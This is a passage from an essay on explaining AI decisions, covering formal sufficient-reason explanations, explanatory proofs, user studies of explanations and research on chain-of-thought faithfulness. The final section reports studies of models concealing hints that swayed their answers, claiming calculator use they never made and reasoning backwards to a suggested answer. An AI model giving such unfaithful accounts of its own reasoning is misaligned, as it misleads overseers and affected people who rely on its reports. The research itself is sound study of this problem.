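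Logicians use the word for a more exact task. They start with a background theory $R$, a set of possible hypotheses $H$ and an observed fact $M$, and look for a set $X$ of hypotheses such that

$$R\cup X \text{ is consistent}\qquad\text{and}\qquad R\cup X\models M$$

where $\models$ means "logically guarantees". A 2025 paper on neural networks by Faezeh Labbaf and others raised a doubt about whether the logical school's explanations are connected to abduction of this kind. Marques-Silva calls the doubt "disconcerting" and gives a short proof that they are.

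In his proof, the theory is the model translated into logic. Each hypothesis states that one feature has its recorded value, and the observed fact is the model's decision. The first condition always holds, because the person's record agrees with the model and with every hypothesis. The second condition defines a sufficient set of features. If $X$ also contains nothing unnecessary, it is a sufficient reason.

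The proof shows that Marques-Silva is right on the formal question. It also shows that these explanations have little in common with the doctor's reasoning. Consistency is automatic because the facts in Ana's case, her debt and her job, are on record rather than hypothesized. The program selects from known facts and doesn't infer new ones, so it doesn't risk settling on a false hypothesis, but it also can't discover anything.

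The name is especially misleading in medicine. If a model predicts bacterial meningitis, a sufficient reason may include low glucose in the spinal fluid. That helps explain the prediction. To explain the low glucose itself, a doctor reasons in the opposite direction, from the finding to the disease that caused it.

### Proofs that verify and proofs that explain

Hempel compared scientific explanation to mathematical proof, and he thought words like "understanding" had no place in an account of the logic of explanation. But mathematicians often want more from a proof than certainty. Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 on a calculator gives 5,050. Pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101, for the same total, and also shows why the total is 5,050 and how to find it for other lists.

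The philosopher Mark Steiner argued in 1978 that an explanatory proof relies on a characteristic property of the things it is about, and that varying this property shows how the theorem would change. Marc Lange has since argued that a proof explains a striking feature of a result, such as a symmetry, when it draws on a similar feature of the problem. In the logic of Xu and colleagues, a person can know that Fermat's Last Theorem, or even a truth of logic, holds without knowing why.

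A witness can also prove something without explaining it, as a discovery in July 2026 showed. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. It claimed that if such a map keeps apart all points that are close enough together, it keeps all points apart. Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions that the AI model Claude Fable had helped to find. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. One of the map's three formulas is

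$$2z_1-3z_1^2z_2-z_1^3z_3$$

This is zero at $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$. Each of the other two formulas also has the same value at all three points, so the map sends them to the same place.

The mathematician Terence Tao found the counterexample extremely quick to check, but he wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it looked like "a massive miracle". More than a thousand coefficients had to cancel, far more than anyone could arrange by adjusting the formulas at random. He then worked through a geometric account that removes most of the mystery.

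Three different pairs of a linear and a quadratic polynomial multiply to $(z-1)(z-2)(z-3)$, because any of the three factors could be the linear one. A small change to a pair doesn't cause this ambiguity as long as the linear factor's root is separate from the quadratic's roots, since we can still tell which root of the new product came from the linear factor. So nearby pairs have different products, but distant pairs can have the same product.

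The last step is to show that a suitable slice of this space of polynomials is ordinary three-dimensional space under another description. Tao proves this by calculation and admits that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. Every step of his proof is equally certain, but some are better explained than others. The explanation Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen give in *Jacobian Conjecture* is also partial, since it accounts for which combinations of variables appear in the formulas but not for their coefficients.

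In September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, stated in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, adds the practical argument that people who don't understand a subject tend to ask the wrong questions about it. Ana would make this mistake if she asked only about her income.

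In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), published on the website Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagrees with the medallists. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and points out that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they don't fully understand. Similarly, an auditor who needs to know whether race ever changes the decisions of a lender's AI model can use a proof that it doesn't, even if the proof is unreadable.

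Ana's question about why debt counts against her is harder than Tao's in one way. Tao found a structure behind most of the Jacobian example, but a trained model may treat debt as it does only because of an accident in the lender's past records. In that case, a better proof about the model wouldn't explain why debt counts against her, and someone would have to look at the records.

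## What people understand from proofs and counterexamples

Experiments can help show whether Ana would understand a proof about her refusal, which philosophical argument can't settle. But different experiments measure different things. In some, people report how much they like an explanation or how easy they found it. Others test understanding, with questions about the explanation or by having people predict what the system will do in a new case. Still others measure task performance, such as how many loan applications people decide correctly with an explanation's help. Ana could like her explanation and still wrongly predict whether the lender would approve her neighbor.

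### Short proofs and long proofs

Most of the experiments with actual proofs come from researchers in Dresden and Saarbrücken who work on description logic, a family of logics for stating general facts about a subject, such as "every cell is a compound". A collection of these statements is an ontology, and a program can derive consequences from it that surprise even the people who wrote it.

Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2022), in *In the Head of the Beholder*, report four experiments on how to present the derivations. In the first, 16 university students who knew some logic read proofs of four odd conclusions from biology and medicine. One was that there are no cell cultures:

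- Every cell culture contains at least one cell, and contains only cells.
- Every cell culture is a material object, and every material object contains an atom.
- So every cell culture contains something that is both an atom and a cell.
- Every cell is a compound, and nothing is both an atom and a compound.
- So there are no cell cultures.

Cell cultures do exist, so one of the starting statements must be wrong (probably "contains only cells"), and the proof helps a reader find it. Each student saw one proof as a long text, one as a short text, one as a long tree diagram and one as a short tree diagram. The short versions left out or merged easy steps.

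The students rated short proofs as easier than long ones, both as text and as diagrams. When they ranked the four versions from 1 (easiest) to 4 (hardest), the short diagram had a median rank of 1.5 and the long text 3.5. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020), a fuller account of the same experiment, adds that students often found the long text long-winded and repetitive.

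These all measure liking. A logic expert watched recordings of the students thinking aloud and scored their understanding from 1 to 3, but Alrabbaa and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment had no objective test. They also excluded a participant who had rated the proofs as easy without understanding them. Their later experiments had objective tests but didn't vary proof length, so they can't show whether people understand short proofs better.

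Arguments for particular kinds of logical explanation often appeal to brevity. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), for example, compares types of explanation partly by their length, on the grounds that people generally prefer short ones. This preference has exceptions. Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2022), in *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies*, interviewed ten people who often work with description logics. Six found a condensed proof easier to understand than a detailed one, one preferred the detailed proof, and three saw no difference. The interviewees disagreed about whether a long proof with simple steps is easier than a short proof with difficult ones.

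### Diagrams and text

The next three experiments in *In the Head of the Beholder* took place online, mostly with people who had never worked with logic. To stop them from using what they already knew, the researchers used nonsense words in some of the proofs, as in "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes."

In the largest experiment, 173 people each read four proofs, two as text and two as tree diagrams. One text and one diagram were interactive, letting readers reveal the proof step by step. Participants answered questions such as which statement could correctly replace a given step. They ranked the diagrams as more comprehensible than the text, but they answered as many questions correctly with the text as with the diagrams.

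That null result is weak evidence, because the questions were too hard. The average score was 2.36 out of 12, and a difference between formats is hard to detect when almost everyone scores near the bottom of the scale. The researchers tried again with 108 people, easier proofs, and letters in place of nonsense words, but the average was still only 2.3 out of 6. They had planned to compare people of high and low reasoning ability, but their ability test no longer predicted scores on the proofs, so they ran no further tests.

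In the experiment with 173 people, the same ability test had predicted scores, while the format of the proof had not. The preference for diagrams also came largely from people who did well on the ability test.

### Why something does not follow

People also ask why an expected conclusion is missing. *In the Heart of the Beholder* (Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, July 2026) compares two kinds of answer. Suppose an ontology lists some ingredients of a Margherita pizza, all of them vegetarian, and defines a vegetarian product as one with only vegetarian ingredients. It doesn't follow that a Margherita is vegetarian, because the list may be incomplete. One kind of answer is a counterexample, such as a Margherita that also has ham on it. The other is an "abductive" explanation, which supplies the missing statement that a Margherita has no other ingredients. The logical school uses "abductive"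 for sufficient reasons, and this kind of explanation isn't one.

Researchers randomly assigned 63 computer science students to see counterexamples, abductive explanations or no explanation. The students then judged whether similar statements followed. The average score out of 24 was 21.2 with no explanation, 21.5 with a counterexample and 20.8 with an abductive explanation, and the differences were not significant.

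This test had the opposite problem from the one with nonsense words, because students without any explanation already got 88% of the answers right, which left little room for improvement. The sample was also well short of the 158 students the researchers had calculated they needed. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether counterexamples help with harder questions. Students also rated counterexamples only slightly higher.

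The researchers also interviewed 18 regular users of Protégé, a program for editing ontologies. The users had to change an ontology so that a missing conclusion would follow, for example that the pizza AmericanHot is spicy. Sixteen preferred abductive explanations to no help, and 15 preferred counterexamples to no help. Ten preferred the abductive explanations to the counterexamples, and six preferred the counterexamples. The task favored the abductive explanations, since each lists statements that would produce the missing conclusion if added. Someone who wanted to know why the conclusion was missing, rather than how to add it, might have chosen differently.

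### Background knowledge

A proof can take many steps to show things its reader already knows. Borgwardt and colleagues tested whether background knowledge makes proofs easier to follow, using invented worlds of magical artefacts and science fiction. They analyzed data from 95 people, each of whom read two proofs, clicking to unfold the steps. Before one of the two, each person watched a video that explained the ideas behind about half its steps.

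The video made no significant difference to how many steps people unfolded, how difficult they found the task or how long they took. They also did no better on a five-question test of the proof's content.

The researchers then repeated the procedure with seven people who knew some logic, and interviewed them afterwards. They found that people could pass the test without looking at the proof, by getting at least three of the five answers from the wording alone. Some had unfolded every step because they doubted what the video had told them. The instructions also conflicted, since people were supposed to unfold steps only when necessary but also to answer questions about the whole proof. So the experiment shows little about background knowledge, and passing the test was poor evidence of understanding the proof.

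### Removing details and grouping them

An experiment with 99 people gives better evidence about understanding, because participants had to apply what they had learned to new cases. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, used a logic program to classify imaginary flowers, mushrooms and cacti. Its explanations, like MYCIN's, traced the rules that led to each classification.

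In a simplified version of the flower task, a flower has a scent if its leaves are spiky, it grows in water or mud, and its head is larger than its leaves. The researchers shortened the traces in two ways. They could remove details that didn't help to tell the flowers apart, such as spiky leaves when all the flowers had them. They could also cluster details that had the same effect, replacing "water" with "water or mud". Some participants saw full traces, some saw traces with one of these changes, and some saw traces with both.

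For each kind of plant, people studied two examples with explanations and then classified six new ones without help. Those who had seen clustered traces were more accurate than those who had seen full traces, whether or not details had also been removed. Removing details alone didn't significantly improve accuracy. People who had seen clustered traces with details removed answered faster than those who had seen full traces or traces that were only clustered. The groups didn't differ significantly in confidence or in how useful they rated the explanations, so people who had learned more didn't notice it.

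The accuracy result is borderline. The overall test gave p = 0.049, which means that if the changes made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this strong 4.9% of the time, just under the usual 5% limit. The two significant comparisons between groups had p = 0.009 and p = 0.016, so neither would pass a strict correction for the six possible pairs among the four groups, which requires p below 0.0083. Only 15 people saw removal alone, compared with 44 who saw both changes, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit of removal. The reported group sizes also add up to 97, not 99.

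If the benefit of clustering is real, it may come from conveying more of the rule rather than from simplicity. A person who reads that a flower needs water because it grows in "water or mud" learns that either condition is enough, which "water" alone wouldn't show. PyXAI's explanations similarly replace "aged 25" with "over 5 and at most 30". The logical school's usual definition requires an explanation to leave out unnecessary features, which is closer to removal, but it doesn't require the remaining features to be general.

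### Proofs that readers can try out

*Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets readers test a proof on numbers they choose. The system uses language models to translate a written proof into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and then links each written step to the formal version.

One of their examples is the theorem that if a whole number $x$ is greater than 2, then $x^2-1$ is not prime. The reason is that

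$$x^2-1=(x-1)(x+1)$$

If the reader moves a slider to 5, the system works out the steps for that number and gets 24, which is 4 times 6. At 2 the product is 1 times 3, or 3, which is prime, and the system marks the step that fails. The reader can see from this counterexample why the theorem needs $x$ to be greater than 2.

Sixteen computer science students used this system for one pair of proofs, and the written proofs with Google's Gemini chatbot for another pair. They then answered questions from memory, and a grader who didn't know which tool they had used scored the answers from 0 to 3. The average was 2.59 with the explorable proofs and 1.67 with the chatbot. A mathematics instructor, who also didn't know which tool the students had used, compared their descriptions of the proofs and preferred those written after using the explorable version in 77.5% of comparisons for one task and 90%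 for the other.

Another test showed no such benefit. Students reordering the scrambled steps of a proof placed 59% correctly after using the explorable proofs and 64% after using the chatbot, but the difference was not significant. The explorable proofs may therefore have helped students grasp what the steps were for without helping them remember the sequence. Thirteen of the 16 students preferred the explorable proofs.

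This is the strongest evidence here that formal proofs can help people understand, but it comes from students already comfortable with proofs, and it doesn't isolate what helped them. On average, students tried 10.8 examples with the explorable proofs and asked the chatbot only 2.8 questions. Kambhamettu and colleagues accept that students may have improved because they could try examples quickly, though they argue that the formal proof made this speed possible. A calculator that filled in the same numbers might have helped as much.

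An earlier tool called e-Proofs used videos to show how the statements in a proof depend on one another. Students liked it, but it didn't measurably improve their comprehension.

### Contrastive explanations

In the experiments more relevant to people like Ana, researchers explain an automated decision to someone with no training in logic. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 people to predict whether a simulated app would judge someone to be over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applied a standard formula to the person's weight, sex, stomach fullness, units of alcohol and time spent drinking.

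One group read counterfactual explanations, for example that drinking 3 units instead of 4 would have kept John under the limit. Another read causal ones, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units." A control group read only that John was over the limit. Everyone made 40 predictions and learned the right answer after each, along with the explanation if their group had one. They then made 40 more predictions without help.

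| Explanation | Correct predictions | Satisfaction (out of 40) | Trust (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| None | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the control group, but got only about two more answers right in every 40. It did not predict significantly better than the causal group, though its satisfaction and trust ratings were clearly higher. Someone who looked only at those ratings would have overestimated how much more people learned from the counterfactual explanations.

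The researchers created the counterfactuals by changing one feature until the formula gave the other answer. Each was therefore a contrastive explanation in the logical school's sense and included a witness. However, the simulated app used a formula with only five inputs, not a machine-learned model.

Other experiments with contrastive explanations have been less encouraging. Warren and colleagues describe one by van der Waa and others, in which a simulated app recommended insulin doses. People who saw contrastive rules felt they understood the app better, but they were no better at predicting its advice and tended to follow it even when it was wrong. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) reports preliminary results in which people who saw counterfactuals may have been worse at predicting a model than people who saw no explanation. It suggests that counterfactuals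 draw attention to the features a person could change, at the expense of the general pattern. That seems plausible, because a contrastive explanation describes one case in which the decision would differ and leaves the rest of the rule unstated.

The choice of counterfactual may also matter. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) compares the closest counterfactuals with more plausible ones, which resemble cases that really occur. People learned an abstract task better from the closest ones, although both groups rated their understanding of the explanations similarly. This is evidence against always leaving out unrealistic cases, but in an abstract task people have no everyday knowledge for an unrealistic case to contradict. A loan applicant does have such knowledge, and might dismiss an unrealistic counterfactual because of it.

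Besides predicting what a system will do, people may also need to work out who is accountable for what it did. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) cites a self-driving car study by Omeiza and others, in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations, but did make people significantly better at working out who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

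### The missing experiment on sufficient reasons

A search of the literature found no experiment in which lay people were given reasons that had been proved sufficient for a machine-learned model's decisions, although one may exist. User tests are scarce even for counterfactual explanations, which are more popular. Warren and colleagues cite a review in which only 21% of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations included user tests.

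The causal explanations in the alcohol experiment are not sufficient reasons, though they look like them. Four units put John over the limit, but they might not put a heavier man over if he drank them more slowly. So people's dislike of these explanations doesn't count against sufficient reasons.

Rules from Anchors come closer. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people each decided eight loan applications. Most had a model's help, and some of these also saw an explanation: an Anchors rule, counterfactuals, SHAP scores or similar past applications. People found the counterfactuals harder to understand than other explanations, but the counterfactuals made their decisions more accurate, mainly because people followed the model more often when it was right. The study tested task performance and didn't measure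 whether people could predict the model. Its Anchors rules also had a target precision of 95% instead of a guarantee.

The evidence is mixed on how well Anchors helps people predict a model's behavior. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) argues that Anchors rules generally work better than charts of feature scores, but it also describes an experiment by Hase and Bansal in which LIME did better than Anchors on tabular data. A solver can refute many of LIME's explanations, so people may still learn something useful about a model from an explanation that fails a logical test.

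Marques-Silva and Ignatiev present formal explanations as a way to deliver trustworthy AI. Whether a proof gives an applicant better grounds for trust depends partly on what she takes it to mean, although the proof is valid even if nobody understands it. Better understanding might not raise trust, since *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports that the better people understood explanations of biased models, the less they trusted the models.

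Nobody knows how often people would misread a sufficient reason, as Ana would if she took her low income to be the only obstacle. Researchers could find out by giving people her explanation and asking whether the lender would approve someone with a high income, a debt and no steady job. The answer doesn't follow from the explanation, so anyone who confidently says yes has inferred something the solver didn't prove.

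## Whether a model's stated reasoning shows how it decided

Nobody can yet give Ana a proof about a large language model, but such a model can produce reasons in plain English. If the lender replaced its rule with a language model that reads each application, the model might write that Ana has a low income, debt and no steady job, that people in this position often miss payments, and that the lender should refuse her. This text is easier to read than a solver's output and looks much like a derivation, but it explains her refusal only if these considerations led the model to refuse.

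*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to find the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is $\sqrt{5^2+12^2}=13$ cm and that the perimeter is $5+12+13=30$ cm. Every step is correct, but this triangle is common in textbooks, and a model that had memorized its perimeter could write the same steps without using them to get the answer.

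### Four conditions for faithfulness

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for stated reasoning:

- Causal relevance: each step makes a difference to the answer. If someone could replace a step with its negation and still get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the answer depends on the stated reasoning and not on something else. Suppose the prompt for the triangle problem also contains the false sum "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model that copies 32 into its last step, without mentioning the source, fails this condition.
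- Completeness: the text includes every factor that was critical to the answer, though it may leave out minor details of the computation.
- Soundness: the reasoning meets the standards of its subject, such as the rules of logic or the law.

An explanation can be sound or faithful without being both, because soundness depends on whether the reasoning meets an outside standard, and faithfulness depends on whether it matches what happened inside the model. Suppose the model misreads Ana's debt of $900 as $9,000 and refuses her for that reason. A faithful explanation would repeat the mistake, so it would be unsound. If the model instead refused her because of her address, an argument about her income and debt could be sound but unfaithful.

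Barez and colleagues accept that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly, but they also call all four of their conditions, including soundness, jointly necessary. The first position makes more sense. Soundness matters for justifying a decision, and software can sometimes check it by translating the stated reasoning into logic, but sound reasoning may still not be how the model reached its answer.

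By the causal conditions, even a proved sufficient reason can be unfaithful, since it may cite features that the lender's program never read.

### Planting a hint

The most common test plants an influence in the prompt and checks whether the model reports it:

- Researchers give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A.
- They give it the same question with a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
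- If the model now answers C, they conclude that the hint changed the answer.
- They then read the reasoning, and score it as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues used a subtler hint, reordering the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The pattern never appeared in the models' explanations, which gave reasons for whatever answer the model had chosen. Those models are long obsolete, but researchers still use the test.

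In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether models that write long reasoning before they answer mention the hints that influenced their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint, so length isn't a reliable sign that the reasoning is complete.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six types of hint on 12 models with downloadable weights. The models mentioned between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the hints that influenced their answers. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hints in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. That gap would matter to Ana because a lender might show her only the final answer.

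The same model can mention hints at very different rates in different tests. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, while James Chua and Owain Evans had found 59%. In another experiment that Young cites, which used logic puzzles, the model mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The rate also depends on the scoring method, as three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

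*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports that 11 models mentioned hints in 20.7% of trials. The rate was 2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are hard to compare with the others because they count every trial, including those in which the hint had no effect. All the hints pointed to wrong answers, so a model that ignored the hint and solved the problem could give a faithful explanation without mentioning it.

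Mehta asked the models in a follow-up whether they had noticed a hint, and they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta infers that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them. But the hint was still in the conversation during the follow-up, so a yes doesn't show what role the hint had played the first time. Instructing the models to look for hints and report them raised the reporting rate to 100%, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of prompts that contained none.

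Most of these tests put the hint in the question itself, whereas a lender's model would get much of its information from files. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the source of the hint matters. In one scenario, about a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the model could learn the user's politics either from the user's message or from a software tool that returned the same text. The researchers then checked whether the model's stated reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

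All 15 models in the experiment recorded this less often when the information came from the tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the user's preference from raw material, such as emails, than when a summary stated the preference. However, only about half the answers matched the user's preference. Since there were only two sides to choose from, many of those matches could be due to chance, in which case the preference had no influence for the model to report.

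*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* describes an experiment in which software removed one object, such as a backpack, from a photograph. Eight models answered a question about both versions. Their reasoning sometimes omitted the object even when removing it greatly changed the probabilities of the answers, and sometimes mentioned it when the change was small. Explanations the models wrote after answering reflected the objects' influence better than reasoning they wrote beforehand, so writing the reasoning first doesn't guarantee a more faithful account.

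### Deleting and corrupting steps

Other tests change or remove the reasoning to find out whether the answer depends on it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues developed four of these in 2023. They had the model answer without reasoning, inserted a mistake into the reasoning, reworded it, or replaced it with meaningless filler. If the answer depends on the reasoning, it should change when a step is wrong or the reasoning is missing, but not when only the wording is different. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied substantially from task to task.

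In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) ran the first of these tests on newer models, using 100 grade-school math problems. The table shows how often a model's answer changed when the prompt asked for only the final number.

| Model | Answers that changed without reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26% |

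By this measure, three of the four models could usually reach the same answer without the reasoning. But unnecessary reasoning can still be faithful. Someone who knows 12 times 12 by heart may still work it out on paper, and the paper then shows how she got the answer that time. The scores also look unstable. When Mehta sampled five responses to each problem instead of one, the score for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 27% to 89%, although sampling more responses shouldn't change how the model writes each one.

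Deleting a single step raises similar problems. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model wrote "144 = 12 × 12" while finding the square root of 144, and still answered 12 when that step was deleted. Language models often have several internal routes to an answer, and when researchers block one, another can take over. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the model didn't originally use the step. A changed answer isn't conclusive either, because the edited text may be unlike anything the model would write, and that alone can make its behavior unpredictable.

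Readers can catch some unfaithful reasoning without an experiment. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found models that made a mistake in one step and silently corrected it later. In the triangle problem, a model might calculate the third side as 16 cm and then add 13 cm to the other two. The final answer of 30 cm would be right, but it couldn't have come from the steps as written.

### Tracing activations

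Researchers can test this more directly by examining a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They look for features, patterns of activations that respond to recognizable things, and trace how these patterns raise or lower the probability of a particular next word. They then strengthen or suppress a feature to see whether the output changes as expected.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues published three such examples on Transformer Circuits Thread, all involving Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, tracing showed that it computed the square root of 64, as its reasoning implied. For the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and tracing suggests that it guessed. In the third example, the prompt suggested that a problem involving the same cosine had the answer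 4. The model worked backwards from 4 to 0.8 and presented 0.8 as the cosine, so that its steps would lead to 4.

The same researchers traced how the model added 36 and 59. Part of the computation worked like a lookup table, with a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, and part was ordinary calculation. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues count this as unfaithful chain of thought. But the model was explaining its computation afterwards, so the example shows less about the reasoning a model writes while working out an answer.

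Tracing is the best of these tests for telling whether a model used the reasoning it states or invented it, but it is laborious and scales poorly. Lindsey and colleagues also accept that the features they found capture only part of what the model does. Chen, Plaat and van Stein used a related method on two small models, copying features from a run with written reasoning into a run without it. This made the answer more probable in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. A finding about one model may therefore not hold for another, even in the same family.

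### How much research relies on stated reasoning

Barez and colleagues surveyed 1,000 papers on chain of thought, dated from April 2024 to June 2025, to see how many depend on the reasoning being faithful to how the model worked. GPT-4o read excerpts from each paper and sorted the papers into five levels of dependence. In 21.7% of them, a central claim would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. Most of these claims were about a method, such as diagnosing a model's errors by reading its reasoning, but in 3.1% of the papers the claim was about safety or readiness for use. Another 15.2% presented the reasoning to readers as an explanation but based no further claims on it.

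The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers, and was 14 of 37 for autonomous robots and 3 of 13 for law and finance. A typical medical system might take a chest scan, estimate the likelihood of lung cancer and write out the steps that supposedly led to the estimate. Its developers then describe it as interpretable because of those steps.

The overall figure is probably too high. A human annotator classified 100 randomly chosen papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and disagreed about 10 that GPT-4o had put in the top two levels. Most of those 10 used stated reasoning in their methods without claiming that it explained anything. A typical sample of 100 would include about 22 papers that GPT-4o had put in the top two levels, so nearly half of those labels may have been wrong. Barez and colleagues report 80% agreement, but they count labels one level apart as agreeing. The papers in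 medicine, robotics, and law and finance went through extra checks, so those figures may be more reliable, although the numbers are small.

Even if the true share is half of what GPT-4o found, more than 100 of the papers rely on an assumption that the tests above often contradict. Developers also monitor stated reasoning for signs of misbehavior, which can work even when the reasoning is incomplete. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some, but in different ways.

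### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A network does many things at once, so any readable account has to leave most of them out. The two researchers first reproduced the usual result in three small models, where at least 80% of the reasoning left out the hint that had changed the answer. When they replaced this reasoning with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one, so reasoning that left out the hint still affected the answer.

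They also drew many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses would mention the hint. If $n$ responses followed the hint and $c$ of them mentioned it, this chance is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

One model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the Stanford professor's hint at least once in 16 responses. Zaman and Srivastava take the steady rise with more responses as a sign that shorter accounts had merely been incomplete. However, this chance can't fall as the number of responses grows, whatever the reason for the omissions. A model that mentions the hint in one response out of ten has about an 81% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16, but nine out of ten applicants would still get an explanation without it. For hints in metadata or marked with black squares, extra responses hardly raised the small models' chance of mentioning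 the hint.

Their best evidence comes from separating two ways in which a hint can affect the answer. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the question with the hint. Let $c$ be the reasoning written without the hint, and $c_h$ the reasoning written with the hint but not mentioning it. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over many questions,

$$\text{direct effect}=p(x_h,c)-p(x,c)$$

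$$\text{indirect effect}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)$$

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers took the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing the professor's hint and attached it to the question without the hint. The probability of the hinted answer changed significantly for all three small models on every dataset, so the reasoning influenced the answer rather than just justifying one already settled. Results for larger models were more mixed. In Qwen-3-32B, reasoning written under the metadata hint made the hinted answer less probable.

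A weakness of the study is that the language model it used to find mentions of the hint was often wrong. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their tests on responses that contained no words from the hint and reached the same conclusions.

Barez and colleagues reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. The indirect effect doesn't remove the danger, because it shows only that the stated reasons influenced the decision, and they may still be incomplete. Suppose Ana's surname leads the lender's model to describe her finances more negatively, and that description changes the decision. The stated reasons would then have affected the outcome, but they would leave out the influence of her surname, which is what Ana would most need to know.

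### Explanations that help with prediction

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give the strongest defence of the explanations that models give of their own answers. They judge an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict the model's answers in similar cases. Suppose a model gives different answers about heart disease for two patients who differ only in age. A faithful explanation of the first answer should mention age, which would help an observer predict the second.

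They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about subjects such as diabetes, income and employees who quit. Five other language models predicted the answer to the second case in each pair, with and without the explanation of the first. If $A_0$ is their accuracy without explanations and $A_1$ their accuracy with them, the score is

$$\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

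For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the score is 30%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 36.5%. Explanations from a different model that gave the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. This suggests a model's own explanation contains some information that an outside observer lacks.

These results strongly suggest that stated reasoning is more than a plausible story. However, most of the predictors' error remained after they read the explanations, and the predictors were language models rather than people. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading them.

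In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve. The second answer is a counterexample to the stated principle. If the principle had been proved to be a sufficient reason for the first choice, no counterexample could exist.

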